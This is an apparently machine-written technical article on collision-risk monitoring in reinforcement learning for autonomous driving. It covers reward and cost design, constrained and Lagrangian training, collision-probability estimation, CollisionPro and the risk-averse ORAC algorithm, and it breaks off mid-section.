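# Collision-risk monitoring in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, and the safe policies trained from it

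## Why does a driving agent need a separate signal for collision risk?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that scored well. A driving agent can learn this way without recordings of human drivers, but it needs a signal for how bad a crash is and how close it is to having one. Collision-risk monitoring covers the components that supply this information, whether engineers use it to train the agent or to overrule it on the road. Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* that most work on reinforcement learning for driving had stayed in simulation, largely because nobody could guarantee that a learned driver was safe.

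### Learning a left turn

When a car waits to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction with no green arrow (an unprotected left turn, in countries that drive on the right), the state is the speed and position of the car and of everything near it at that moment. The agent knows the state only through its sensor data, called the observation. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) sets up a driving task in which the observation includes 120 readings from a simulated laser scanner, 12 more that mark the edge of the road, the car's steering angle, heading and speed, and the next ten points of the planned route. An action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for acceleration and one for steering. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns the observation into probabilities over actions, so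 the agent keeps trying different actions.

After each action the simulator returns a reward. Keswani and Bhattacharyya reward distance covered along the route and subtract penalties for pointing the wrong way or drifting from the lane centre. They add 10 if the car reaches its destination and take off 5 if the drive ends for some other reason, such as running out of time. The agent does not maximise the next reward but the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

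return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1. At γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash five seconds ahead counts about 60% as much as a crash now. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, the discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

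Most methods in this field train an actor network, which is the policy, alongside a critic network, which predicts the return that will follow from a given state. Suppose the critic values the car's position at the stop line at 6. The car pulls out, collects a reward of 0.1, and reaches a state that the critic values at 8. With a discount factor of 0.99, the updated estimate for the stop line is 0.1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.02, which is 2.02 more than the critic predicted. Training then raises the critic's prediction towards 8.02 and makes the actor more likely to pull out in similar situations. If the car had crashed, the bad reward would have lowered the critic's prediction and made the actor less likely to pull out.

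This loop runs millions of times and produces plenty of crashes, so it runs in simulators. Three of them recur in the literature.

- Safety-Gymnasium is a suite of simulated robot tasks and not a traffic simulator. In its navigation tasks a simple robot heads for a goal or pushes a box while avoiding marked hazards, and in its velocity tasks a legged robot runs forward under a speed limit.
- MetaDrive is an open-source driving simulator that can replay recorded traffic. Keswani and Bhattacharyya used it to turn recordings from Waymo and nuPlan, two large driving datasets, into scenes where the other vehicles react to the agent.
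- CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving that renders camera images, so an agent can learn from pixels.

### What a single score gets wrong

In the training loop, only the numbers the designer assigns distinguish a crash from a slow drive. It is hard to choose the penalty for crashing in the obvious design, which subtracts that penalty from a single reward that also increases with progress.

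Suppose crossing early, in front of an oncoming car, earns 1 point more than waiting but ends in a crash 1 time in 1,000. With a crash penalty of P, crossing early gains 1 − P/1,000 points on average, so it earns more than waiting whenever P is below 1,000. Even with a penalty of 100, the average gain is 0.9 points, and an agent trained to maximize its reward will learn to cut in front of traffic. A car that did this twenty times a day would crash about once every fifty days.

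With a crash penalty of P, the agent will accept a crash risk of up to 1/P for each point of reward it earns from progress. Nobody sets that limit directly. If an engineer later doubles the reward for progress because the car drives too slowly, the agent will accept twice the risk for the same progress, even though the penalty hasn't changed.

Published reward functions have made this mistake on a large scale. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compared two drives under nine of them: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. The researchers then worked out, for each function, how many kilometres per collision would make driving exactly as good as staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate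 for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, and the most cautious would have approved a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, which nobody should hold to road standards.)

Some reward values have changed little in the five years since the survey. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those terminal terms alone, and counting a parked car as zero, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked even if 7 drives in 10 end in a collision with another vehicle and the other 3 arrive. Such a reward does not describe acceptable driving by itself, but a separate cost signal can make up for that.

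A very large collision penalty, such as a million points, can stop the agent from learning to drive, because it drives badly early in training. If it crashes on one attempted turn in five, it loses an average of 200,000 points per attempt and learns never to leave the stop line. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues propose fixing the true penalty at a level that would be acceptable on real roads, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it as the driving improves. In practice, designers appear to be less systematic. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards had tuned them by hand until the trained agent looked satisfactory.

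A crash penalty also gives the agent no signal until it crashes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that under a plain collision penalty, a drive full of near misses scores the same as a careful one. Some designers therefore add penalties that grow as the predicted time to a collision shrinks, but each one adds another weight to tune.

### A limit in place of a penalty

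The alternative is to keep crashes out of the reward altogether and record them as a cost, a second number that the simulator returns at each step. In the simplest case the cost is 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process is the ordinary kind with such a cost added, along with a limit d on how much of it the policy may run up:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

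Here π is the policy, J_R(π) its expected return and J_C(π) its expected total cost. If a drive ends at the first collision and the designer ignores discounting, J_C is the share of drives that end in a crash, and d = 0.001 means one crash per thousand drives. An engineer or a regulator can debate whether that limit is acceptable, but to judge a collision penalty of 1,000 they would first need to know what else is in the reward.

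In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued for making constrained reinforcement learning the standard formalism, and released Safety Gym, the forerunner of Safety-Gymnasium, to measure progress on it. They argued that a designer cannot tell which penalty will produce a desired level of safety without first training the agent, and that even a fixed penalty that eventually yields a safe policy does nothing to keep the agent within the limit during training. They also observed that once a system is safe enough, making it safer gains little. A limit reflects this better than a penalty, which keeps rewarding the agent for every further improvement in safety.

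Standard training algorithms maximise one number and cannot handle a limit directly. The Lagrangian method gets round this by folding the limit back into a single objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on cost. Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current λ, then measures the cost and adjusts λ. The usual rule, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it, is

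new λ = max(0, λ + η (J_C − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With invented numbers for the left turn, take a limit of 0.01 crashes per turn (far too lax for a road, but easy to follow), η = 1,000 and a starting multiplier of 20.

| Batch of practice turns | Crashes per turn | Excess over the limit | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | +0.030 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.020 | +0.010 | 50 | 60 |
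| 3 | 0.005 | −0.005 | 60 | 55 |

When the crash penalty λ is 20, a risky move that gains 1 point is worth taking if its chance of causing a crash is below 1 in 20. In the first batch, the car crashes far more often than the limit allows, so λ jumps to 50 and the acceptable risk falls to 1 in 50. The policy changes only a little with each training step, so it is still adjusting in the second batch, and λ rises again. By the third batch, the car crashes at half the permitted rate and λ starts to fall.

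The multiplier λ is a crash penalty, because for a fixed λ the Lagrangian differs from the single mixed score only by a constant. But the designer now specifies the tolerable crash rate, and training finds the penalty that produces it. Spoor and colleagues cite a proof that constrained problems of this kind have no duality gap, so solving for the best multiplier solves the original problem.

In practice, λ can lag behind the policy, as the table shows. After the third batch the policy is well inside the limit, but λ is 55 because it still includes the violations from the first two. The car will keep refusing gaps it is allowed to take until λ falls, and λ may then fall so far that the crash rate rises again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified this as the behaviour of an integral controller, which reacts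 to accumulated error and so tends to overshoot and oscillate. They added one term that reacts to the current violation and another that reacts to how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to reduce the same oscillation, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the instability as widely recognised even with a single multiplier.

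Ray and colleagues ran PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm, with and without a Lagrange multiplier on 18 Safety Gym tasks. The multiplier removed about 97% of the cost above the allowed limit, but also 76% of the return. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a robot that ignores hazards reaches its goal faster.

Spoor and colleagues did 2,480 training runs on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including one in which a robot drives to a series of goals among hazards. On that task, with the cost limit at 10, the ordinary update rule kept the average cost at 9.1 but earned a return of only 6.6. A version of Stooke's controller earned 22.3, but its average cost was 27.5. With the limit at 25, neither rule met it, nor did the best fixed multiplier, though two of the three missed by only about half a point. No update rule was best on all eight tasks, and only one task had the same best method at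 both limits tested. They tested the controller with a single group of settings and with its rate-of-change term switched off, so the results don't settle how well this family of controllers works in general. They do suggest that the limit works as a target that training lands near, and individual runs vary widely around the average.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that a limit on expected cost still permits unsafe states. A policy can meet a limit of 1 crash in 1,000 turns on average by keeping crash risk low at almost every junction, even if the risk is high at one. Some methods respond by limiting the worst outcomes instead of the average, as ORAC does with conditional value at risk. An event that occurs once in 1,000 turns is also just as hard to learn about from a cost as from a reward.

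One objection to a separate cost function is that designers can get it wrong too. Keswani and Bhattacharyya assign a cost of 2 to any crash and 2 to leaving the road, so scraping a bumper counts the same as hitting a pedestrian. Ray and colleagues concede that designers can misspecify a cost as easily as a reward. But they conjecture that a good cost function should carry over from one task to the next, where a reward would not, because "do not hit people" means the same thing whatever the agent's task. This seems reasonable for driving, where the list of things not to hit changes less than the route does.

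### From a cost to a forecast

The agent receives a cost of 1 at the moment of impact, seconds after it decided to turn, so it must learn to predict that cost in advance. Model-free methods learn only from past outcomes. They train a cost critic, built like the ordinary critic, to predict the total future cost of an action without representing how other cars will move. Model-based methods first learn to predict what the surroundings will do next, then use those predictions to test actions. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that Lagrangian methods dominate the model-free approach. It describes a choice between algorithms that reuse old experience, which need less data but produce biased estimates, and algorithms that learn more steadily but need far more driving. A model-based agent can learn more from each real drive, but errors in its model also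 affect its decisions. If the model's training data includes no oncoming cars that speed up at an amber light, every left turn the agent simulates will look safe.

Whichever way the forecast comes about, engineers can put it to work in three places.

The forecast can be used **as a cost in training** and dropped after training. Wen and colleagues train a third network for risk alongside the actor and the critic, and update the policy only in ways that should keep expected risk under a bound. At the junction, the trained car tends to wait for longer gaps. The forecast adds no computing time on the road, but it also gives no protection there if the car meets a new situation.

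An agent can use a forecast of collision risk to test each move before making it. It estimates the risk of several candidate actions (go now, creep forward, wait) and discards those above a threshold. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier system by Bouton and co-workers that did this with a model of collision probability. It was accurate for a small set of discrete situations and actions, but did not extend to continuous steering and acceleration. *SafeDreamer* (2023) uses a learned world model to include predicted cost in its planning, and its other variants use the same model to train an actor.

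A separate risk signal can trigger an override when the estimated risk of the policy's next action exceeds a threshold. In SafeDAgger, which Hu and colleagues review, a second network predicts whether the main policy's decision is safe and hands control to a reference policy if it is not. A shield instead corrects the action itself. Overrides like these can be added to a policy that someone else trained, and they can catch errors that training missed.

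Errors in the risk estimate have different effects in training and in an override. If the estimate is too high during training, the car learns never to turn left, and the engineers will notice before it leaves the simulator. If it is too high in an override, the car brakes unnecessarily in the middle of the junction. An estimate that is too low is worse in the override than in training, because the override is often the last check before the car moves.

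Some designs fall between these uses. Keswani and Bhattacharyya train a network to predict how many steps remain until the next violation, and feed its output to the policy as an extra observation. The policy still receives this prediction after deployment, but the prediction doesn't restrict which actions it can take.

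## How is the risk of a collision estimated?

The simplest forecast of a collision uses the gap to another vehicle and the speed at which that gap is shrinking. More elaborate methods predict where the other vehicle may go and calculate how likely the two vehicles are to collide, or train a neural network on thousands of simulated drives to estimate the risk. Every method assumes something about what the other driver will do next.

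### Time to collision

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

If a car is 30 m behind another and gaining on it at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 3 s. Radar or a laser scanner measures the distance and closing speed, an engineer can check the answer by hand, and the calculation needs no training data.

Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, assumes that both cars hold their speeds. Suppose a car doing 25 m/s is 30 m behind one doing 15 m/s. The time to collision is 3 s, but if the front car starts to brake at 5 m/s², the gap closes in 2 s. The measure also shows no risk from tailgating at a matched speed until the front car brakes. If both cars are doing 20 m/s with 10 m between them, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, yet the same braking would cause a crash 2 s later unless the second driver reacted.

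Systems usually measure the gap along the car's own lane, so they assign no time to collision to a vehicle approaching on a side road until it enters that lane. The same is true of the oncoming car in a left turn, at least until the turn has begun.

Using the straight-line distance instead causes false alarms. For example, suppose one car is 30 m short of a crossroads at 10 m/s, and another is 30 m short of it on the crossing road at 15 m/s. They are 42 m apart and the distance is shrinking at almost 18 m/s, which gives a time to collision of 2.4 s. But the faster car gets through first, and their centres never come closer than about 8 m. An engineer can fix this case by projecting both cars forward in straight lines and calculating their closest approach. However, the projection leaves out turns and changes of speed, which both occur in an unprotected left turn.

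### Collision probability from predicted positions

A probabilistic method replaces the single assumed future with a spread of possible ones. It takes as inputs the car's planned path, the dimensions of both vehicles and, for each future moment t, a probability distribution p over the other vehicle's position and heading x. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LAVQA*, a system that helps remote operators guide self-driving cars, write the collision probability as an integral. In slightly simplified form it is

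P(t) = ∫ overlap(x) · p(x) dx

where overlap(x) is 1 if the two vehicles would touch with the other one at x, and 0 if not. The integral adds up the probability of every position that would mean contact. A computer can approximate it by drawing 1,000 positions from the distribution and counting overlaps, so that 30 overlaps give a probability of 3%. This is Monte Carlo sampling, and it is slow when the risk is small. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, those 1,000 draws would contain one overlap on average, and often none.

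Faster methods simplify the geometry. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) covers each vehicle with two or three circles, because two circles overlap exactly when their centres are closer than the sum of their radii. In *Analytic Collision Risk Calculation for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, Philipp and Goehring use an octagon for which they can solve the integral analytically. They checked the results against Monte Carlo sampling in simulated and real scenes.

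*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* first tests whether the two shapes overlap. If they do, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance D, which is the car's distance from the other road user's predicted position in units of the prediction's spread, and converts it into a collision probability of exp(−D²/2). This is quick to compute, but the result can differ greatly from the overlap integral. When the car is exactly at the predicted position, D is 0 and the formula gives a probability of 1, however uncertain the prediction is. If the prediction had a standard deviation of 20 m in each direction, the true probability of two ordinary cars overlapping there would be under 2%.

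The probability of a collision also doesn't reflect how severe it would be. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* weights each collision by its severity, so a head-on crash adds more to the risk than an equally likely rear-end one. The weighting changed the computing time by at most about 8 microseconds, so severity can be included without a meaningful delay.

All these calculations depend on the predicted positions. Xie and colleagues tested theirs in CARLA on a left turn across the path of an oncoming car, predicting positions with an extended Kalman filter, which extrapolates from a vehicle's recent motion. The true risk began to rise 4.5 s into the drive and reached its maximum by 4.9 s. With a delay of only 0.1 s between observation and response, the estimate registered high risk 0.71 s late. The estimate also zigzagged. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the abruptness of the turn,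 which the filter may not predict reliably. Their method also considers only the nearest vehicle, but at a junction a faster car further away may be more dangerous.

### Adding up the risk over a manoeuvre

P(t) is the probability of a collision at a single moment, but to choose between turning now and waiting, a planner needs the risk of the whole turn. Adding the probabilities of successive moments can count the same collision more than once. *On Blocking Collisions between People, Objects and other Robots* (2018) points out that by any given moment a collision may already have happened, with the objects still in contact, so a correct total counts only first contacts.

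Suppose the overlap probability is 10% at each of ten successive moments. Adding these probabilities gives a 100% chance of at least one overlap, while treating the moments as independent gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But the chance is only 10% if the overlap occurs in the same 10% of possible futures at every moment, because in those futures the other car has pulled across and stopped.

In *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, Weiss and Behl (2025) estimate collision risk during overtaking in autonomous racing with a fast two-stage approximation.

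The first stage estimates P(t). Weiss and Behl represent the other car by five points, its centre and four corners, and calculate for each the probability p_k that it falls inside the overtaking car's rectangle. They do this by Gauss-Legendre cubature, which approximates an integral by a weighted sum of the function's values at a few carefully placed points. Here it takes a 12 × 12 grid and no random sampling. They then combine the five results as if they were independent:

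P(t) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Checking five points, a car's four corners and its centre, is enough to detect an overlap between two parallel cars of the same size, since one can't overlap the other without a corner going inside. The check can miss a collision at a junction, because when one car drives its nose into the middle of another's side, the struck car's corners and centre can all lie outside the striking car's rectangle.

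The second stage treats collisions as a Poisson process, a model of events that arrive at random at some rate λ. The process is "non-homogeneous" because the rate changes with time. Over a very short interval dt the chance of no collision is 1 − λ dt, and multiplying these chances over the whole manoeuvre gives

probability of a collision = 1 − exp(−∫ λ(t) dt)

A constant collision rate of 0.02 per second over 3 seconds gives a collision probability of 1 − exp(−0.06), or about 5.8%. Weiss and Behl calculate the rate λ from the overlap probability P as λ = P/(1 − P), which is 0 when overlap is impossible and grows without limit as overlap becomes certain. They calculate λ at 24 moments over a 6-second horizon.

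The conversion is a rule of thumb. P/(1 − P) has no units, but the method uses it as a rate per second. If time were measured in tenths of a second, the same 0.02 over the same 3 s would give 45%. Weiss and Behl justify their choice mainly by how well it worked on their data, so there is little reason to expect it to work unchanged in city traffic.

The method worked well on that data. Weiss and Behl extracted 446 overtakes from the telemetry of a Formula One video game and compared each estimate with the share of 2,000 sampled trajectories that hit the overtaking car's path. Their method was off by 6.5 percentage points on average and took 1 millisecond, compared with 55 milliseconds for the full sampling. The best competing method was off by 13.5 points, and a method that treated successive moments as independent was off by 45. Replacing the cubature with dense sampling only reduced the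 error to 5.8 points, so most of the remaining error seems to come from the conversion to a rate.

This test checks the risk calculation more than the predictions behind it. The method and the sampling used the same predictions, which Weiss and Behl centred on the path the other car actually took, with a standard deviation that grew from 0.1 m to 1 m over 6 s. A car on the road can't know that path in advance. The average error of 6.5 percentage points is also far too large for checking a limit of one crash per thousand drives. Weiss and Behl leave to future work any tests that use the estimate to steer a car.

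### Reading a cost critic as a probability

A learned estimate, such as a cost critic's, does without an explicit forecast of positions. Without discounting, the critic's prediction for action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = expected value of c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …

If the critic is trained to predict the total of a signal that is 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise, and the drive ends at the first collision, then the total for each drive is either 0 or 1. The expected total therefore equals the probability of a collision. For a given state and action, the critic's output estimates the probability of a future collision if the current policy keeps driving. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) uses this equality to define a failure predictor for a trained agent.

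The critic can learn this number one step at a time. *MESA* (2021) gives the training target as

target = c + γ (1 − c) Q(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The factor (1 − c) removes everything after a collision, so each crash counts once. Take γ = 1, a 2% chance of crashing in this step, and a 5% chance of crashing later if the car survives it. The average target is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069, which is the correct overall probability.

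If a crash has a cost of 2, as in Keswani and Bhattacharyya's task, the critic predicts twice the probability of a crash. If the drive continues after a bump, the critic predicts the expected number of steps that incur a cost, which can exceed 1.

Ending the drive at a collision also affects the critic for reward. *ReBound* (2026) studies a car that learns without manual resets and recovers from its collisions. If training sets the value after a collision to zero, the critic leaves out all the reward the car would have earned after recovering. *ReBound* calls this a "hidden collision penalty", and its size changes as the policy improves. A designer who moves collisions out of the reward and into a separate cost may still leave this unintended penalty in the reward.

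Most critics use discounting, so their output is not a plain probability. At γ = 0.99, a crash that is certain to happen counts as 0.61 if it is 50 steps ahead and 0.13 if it is 200 steps ahead. An output of 0.61 could therefore mean a certain crash in 50 steps or a 61% chance of one right now. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) calls this quantity a "discounted probability" of failing. It can be interpreted as the probability that the car crashes before the drive ends harmlessly, if each step had a 1% chance of ending the drive that way.

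On an endless drive, any policy with a constant risk per step will crash eventually, so the undiscounted probability is 1 everywhere and can't help the car choose an action. Discounting avoids this problem and gives less weight to distant crashes, which the car has more time to avoid. But a limit on the discounted value is not a limit on the crash rate. With a threshold of 0.2, an action that leads to a certain crash 200 steps later would pass.

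A critic can also be wrong because its training data contain few crashes. *Learning to be Safe* proves a bound on the discounted failure probability of a policy that rejects actions above a threshold, but the proof assumes the hard part, that the critic is already accurate for every state and action the agent encounters. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) instead trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so that its errors tend to make the agent too cautious. This is sensible for exploration, but the critic's output can no longer be read as a probability.

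*CorrectionPlanner* (2026) trains a classifier to predict only whether a collision will occur within the next k planning steps, using simulated drives produced by the policy and a learned model of the surroundings. The fixed window avoids the ambiguity of discounting, but the classifier can only learn from the kinds of collision that the learned model generates.

A poor estimate of collision risk can harm driving performance more than having no estimate. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) adds a learned collision signal to an existing driving network, which was trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and tests it in the CARLA simulator. Fine-tuning without the signal slightly lowered performance, and fine-tuning with a noisy version lowered it further. The researchers then retrained the signal with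 multiple-instance learning, in which each label applies to a whole clip and the network must find the relevant moments. This version raised the overall driving score 14% above the original network's.

### CollisionPro

None of these critics gives the time of a likely crash separately from its probability. *Collision Probability Distribution Estimation via Temporal Difference Learning* (Steinecker, Luettel and Maehlisch, 2024) introduced CollisionPro to separate the two. Its network has 20 outputs, which estimate the probability of a collision within 0.1 s, within 0.2 s, and so on up to 2 s. If the output for 1 s is 10% and the output for 2 s is 40%, there is a 30% chance of a crash between 1 s and 2 s from now. A planner can respond more gently to these estimates than to a 40% chance of a crash within 0.5 s.

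The training method is temporal difference learning, the same principle by which the critic at the stop line updated its prediction from the value of the next state. An ordinary critic can use its own next prediction because it looks ahead indefinitely. CollisionPro's 2-second estimate can't, since the next 2-second estimate covers a later stretch of time. Steinecker and colleagues solve this by having each output learn from its shorter neighbour:

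target for pᵢ(s) = 1 if the car crashes in the next step, otherwise pᵢ₋₁(s′)

Here pᵢ is the probability of a crash within i steps. After a tenth of a second without a crash, training moves the 2.0-second estimate for the previous state towards the 1.9-second estimate for the new state. The 0.1-second output learns only from whether a crash occurs. In practice, training blends targets that look between one and ten steps ahead, and adds penalties when an output leaves the range from 0 to 1 or when the probability falls as the horizon grows.

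The alternative to temporal difference learning is to wait 2 s and record whether the car crashed, which gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. In *The Surprising Efficiency Of Temporal Difference Learning For Rare Event Prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) proved that a form of temporal difference learning can estimate very small probabilities with far less data than direct counting. Their proof covers systems with a finite number of states, not neural networks, so it supports CollisionPro's approach but does not guarantee its results.

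Steinecker and colleagues trained the network in CARLA's Town02, with 30 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Many of the vehicles sped, ran red lights or followed too closely. The car itself followed a fixed set of rules, drove 25% over the speed limit and braked when a simple 1.5-second projection showed a conflict. The network received three consecutive bird's-eye images of the scene. The car had 744 collisions in 2,000 drives. During training, the researchers sampled the moments connected with collisions ten times as often as the rest and reduced their weight to compensate.

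The researchers then examined 50 collisions that were not in the network's training data. The table gives the share detected from the network's 2-second output at three alarm thresholds.

| Time before impact | Alarm at 1.25% | Alarm at 5% | Alarm at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.4 s | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.4–0.8 s | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| 0.8–1.2 s | 98% | 88% | 72% |
| 1.2–1.6 s | 96% | 64% | 50% |
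| 1.6–2.0 s | 88% | 66% | 38% |

A car doing 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² takes about 1.7 s to stop, so the bottom row matters most for avoiding a crash by braking alone. In that row, an alarm threshold of 20% catches 38% of collisions. Steinecker and colleagues think it misses the rest mainly because other road users are unpredictable that far ahead, not because the network learned badly. This is plausible, but the test can't separate the two explanations.

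The lowest threshold looks much better, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate. A network that always answered 2% would score 100% throughout that column. Steinecker and colleagues reply that false alarms don't exist in a probabilistic framework, because a quiet outcome doesn't contradict a 5% forecast. That is true of one forecast and not of a thousand, about 50 of which should end in a crash. They do report that the average signed error on unseen drives approached zero during training, but overestimates in some situations can cancel underestimates in others. (Calibration studies check for exactly this.)

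CollisionPro also learned collision probabilities for one fixed driving policy. Once the car brakes in response to a warning, it is no longer following that policy. Steinecker and colleagues suggest training the estimate together with a reinforcement learning agent, so that both change together, or estimating a separate probability for each action. The second option would suit a choice such as go or wait, but not continuous steering. *Risk-aware controller for autonomous vehicles using model-based collision prediction and reinforcement learning*, an earlier paper, uses a collision model built from Gaussian processes (a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction) and vehicle dynamics to produce the state that the agent observes.

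Nobody appears to have published a driving policy trained with CollisionPro. The examples on its code page (UniBwTAS, *CollisionPro*) are a random walk and a set of moving circles. Members of the same group later put a reinforcement learning agent on a real car, which followed a recorded 1.9 km route on a closed test area at up to about 40 km/h (Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*). The agent's reward covers path-keeping, speed and smoothness but has no collision term, and the paper doesn't cite CollisionPro.

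## How does ORAC learn to avoid rare, costly outcomes?

ORAC, short for Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic, is a training algorithm that limits the cost of an agent's worst outcomes instead of its average cost. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues designed it in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) because an agent trained under such limits may avoid every action with a possible high cost, and so explore too little to find a good policy. ORAC monitors risk with a set of cost critics, which predict how high the future cost of an action might be, and has no separate collision detector. They tested it on a maze, on simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium and on the energy supply of a building, but not on cars. Another group has since tried a variant in a traffic simulator.

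### What a limit on average cost allows

An episode is one complete run of a task, such as a single drive. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten, so its average cost is 10. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use this example in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* to show that a policy can meet a limit of 25 on average cost while one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit.

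Trained agents can behave this way too. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal past hazards, using a Lagrange multiplier to hold its average cost to 15. In 300 test runs the average cost was 14.3, but the worst tenth of the runs averaged 141.8. Those 30 runs account for about 99% of the total cost. The multiplier reacts only to the average, so it would respond the same way to a robot with a cost of 14.3 on every run.

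Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures the bad runs directly. It is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. To estimate it from 100 episodes at α = 0.1, sort them by cost and average the ten most expensive, which gives 100 in the first example. As a formula, it is

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here q(u) is a quantile, the cost that a share u of outcomes does not exceed. At α = 1 the CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. (McCarthy and colleagues' equations switch between this α and 1 − α, but in their experiments α is the worst share.) The training problem becomes

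maximise J_R(π) subject to CVaR_α(π) ≤ d

The effect of this constraint depends on the cost function. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the drive, and the share p of drives that end in a crash is smaller than α. The worst share α of drives then contains every crash plus some safe drives, so their average cost, the CVaR, is p/α. At α = 0.05, a CVaR limit of 0.02 permits one crash per thousand drives, as does an average limit of 0.001. If every crash has the same cost, a CVaR limit is equivalent to a tighter average limit. It does more when outcomes differ in severity, for example if hitting a pedestrian is assigned a far higher cost than scraping a bumper.

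### Predicting a range of costs

ORAC extends Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which is itself built on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that stores past experience, learns from it repeatedly, and gives the policy a small bonus for keeping its actions varied. WCSAC's cost critic predicts the distribution of possible future costs, not only their average, and calculates the CVaR from it. Leaving out the bonus for variety, the actor looks for actions with a high value of

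Q_R(s, a) − λ × CVaR_α(s, a)

where Q_R is the reward critic's prediction. Training adjusts the multiplier λ as before, but compares the limit with the estimated CVaR instead of the average cost.

In the 2021 version, Yang and colleagues assumed that future costs follow a bell curve, so the critic estimates only their mean and variance. The CVaR of the worst 10% is then the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. This is quick to calculate, but a bell curve describes rare disasters poorly. The policy that costs 100 in one episode out of ten has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The formula gives a worst-10% cost of about 63, but the true value is 100.

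The method still worked on the robot. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth of test runs had an average cost of 14.3, just inside the limit of 15. But the robot kept well away from the hazards, which lowered the average cost across all runs to 1.4 and reduced the return from 0.27 to −0.43.

*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) presents the later version of WCSAC that ORAC builds on. In this version, the critic can predict quantiles, which don't require costs to follow a bell curve. Each of ORAC's cost critics uses 32 quantiles.

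Training fits each quantile with a lopsided penalty. For the 95% quantile, a prediction that is too low incurs 19 times the penalty of one that is too high by the same amount. The prediction therefore settles at a level that about one outcome in twenty exceeds. Otherwise, the critic learns from step to step as an ordinary critic does.

With 32 evenly spaced quantiles and α = 0.25, the CVaR is the average of the highest eight. At α = 0.05, fewer than two quantiles fall in the worst 5%, so the estimate depends on outcomes the agent has rarely observed. In the maze, McCarthy and colleagues used a network that can produce a quantile at any level, and they sampled only levels in the worst fraction α.

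As Tetteh and Fleming point out, the critic's CVaR is also discounted and starts from a particular state and action, while a test after training adds up the undiscounted cost of whole episodes. A policy can therefore satisfy the limit according to its critic and exceed it in the test.

### Optimism in exploration

If a risk-averse agent's critic overestimates the cost of a route the agent has seldom tried, the agent avoids that route and collects no new experience to correct the estimate. ORAC addresses this by separating two kinds of uncertainty.

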